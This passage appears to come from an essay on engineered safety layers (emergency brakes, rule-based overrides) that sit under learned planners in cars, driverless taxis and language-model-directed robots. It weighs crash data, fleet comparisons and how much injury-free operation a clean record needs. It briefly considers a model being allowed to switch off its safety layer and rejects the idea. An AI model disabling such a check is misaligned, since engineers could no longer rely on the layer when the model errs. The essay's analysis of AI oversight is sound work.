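An emergency brake works the same way whether a person or a neural network is driving. If a car is closing on a stationary lorry, the same deceleration stops it in the same distance either way. The field data therefore fairly directly support premise 2, that an engineered reflex can prevent a large share of collisions without any information about the planner's intentions. They also support giving the reflex control of the brakes rather than having it only warn the planner, which matches what happened when researchers put safety rules in a language model's prompt.

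The 50% figure doesn't carry over to learned planners, because they fail for different reasons than human drivers do. A driver looking at a phone misses the car ahead, but the radar still detects it. If a learned planner and the brake share cameras, both may miss the same object. Suppose 40% of the planner's collisions involve an object that neither detects. A brake that prevents half of the others would then cut total collisions by only 30%.

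The layer may also have more collisions to prevent under a learned planner than under a human driver. In the SafetyNet simulations, the network on its own collided far more often than any licensed driver does. A percentage reduction means little without the starting collision rate, because a high starting rate could make the reduction look better, as it did in SafetyNet, while still leaving more collisions per mile than a good driver has with no layer.

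Drivers and pilots can also switch off or override some of these systems, which premise 1 wouldn't allow. That option makes sense for an F-16 pilot, who may know something that isn't on the terrain map. A language model may also have information that the safety layer lacks, but an engineer who lets the model switch the layer off can no longer count on the layer when the model is wrong.

### Driverless fleets and workplaces

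Crash rates for driverless taxis can't show how much the engineered checks contribute to safety, although these taxis seem more relevant because learned software makes many of their decisions. If an operator reported 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, the checks might explain some of the difference, but so might the laser scanners that cover every direction, the choice of streets and weather, and the absence of drunk driving.

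Comparing one fleet with another is no more reliable. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, whereas most Teslas that use the company's driving software have a driver who must supervise it. When that driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded, even if the software would have caused one. Operators may also report different kinds of crashes, with one including every scraped bumper and another only crashes that set off an airbag. The fleets also mix learned and engineered parts differently, so even if every crash were recorded, a difference between fleets would have several possible causes.

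An operator could design a better comparison if its cars run an end-to-end model in parallel with a conventional rule-based program that can overrule it. The operator would install a new version of the rule-based program in half the fleet a few months before the other half, and change nothing else. Comparing the two halves' crash rates over those months would isolate the effect of the change, because the cars, streets and learned model would be the same. Nobody would have to drive without protection, but the result would show only the value of the improvement, not of the whole rule-based layer.

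A more basic limitation of workplace injury records is that most robots in factories and warehouses follow fixed programs, with no learned planner above them. If one of these robots crushes the hand of a technician who reaches into its cage, the accident may reveal a fault in the guarding or the stopping routine, but not whether engineered primitives can keep a planner's bad plan from causing a collision.

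Total injury rates can also be misleading. When a warehouse installs robots that bring shelves to workers, people walk less and pick faster. Collisions with forklifts could fall while strained shoulders become more common, so the total could rise or fall. A study of robot safety would need to count contacts with robots separately and divide that count by the hours people and robots spend near each other.

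### How long a clean record has to be

None of the field studies above covers robots directed by a language model or a VLA. Developers of such robots will probably have clean records long before they have good accident statistics, so it's useful to know what a clean record proves.

Suppose a robot causes an injury with probability p in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of n hours without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

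(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* is a rule of thumb for estimating the highest failure rate consistent with a failure-free trial. After 10,000 robot-hours with no injuries, a developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 10,000 hours. At that upper limit, a household robot that works two hours a day would injure someone about once every four and a half years, and 1,000 such robots would cause about 220 injuries a year.

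Showing that the injury rate is below one per million hours would take three million hours without an injury. A thousand household robots would need about four years to accumulate them. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which people will use the robot, because hours in an empty kitchen don't measure the risk to toddlers.

Measuring the layer's effect takes even more data, because both groups need enough injuries to compare. Suppose robots cause one injury per 10,000 hours with a basic layer and half as many with a better one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 470,000 hours with each version, or roughly 650 households in each group for a year. They should expect about 47 injuries with the basic layer and 24 with the better one, so few developers would want to run the study, and ethics committees would be even less likely to approve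 it.

Counting the layer's interventions would give an answer much sooner, but not every intervention prevents a collision. Auto GCAS acts so late that nearly every activation probably does, whereas a robot set to stop early might stop fifty times a day for people it was never going to touch. To find out how many stops prevented collisions, engineers could record the planner's command and the sensor data around each stop, then simulate the next few seconds as if the layer had let the command through.
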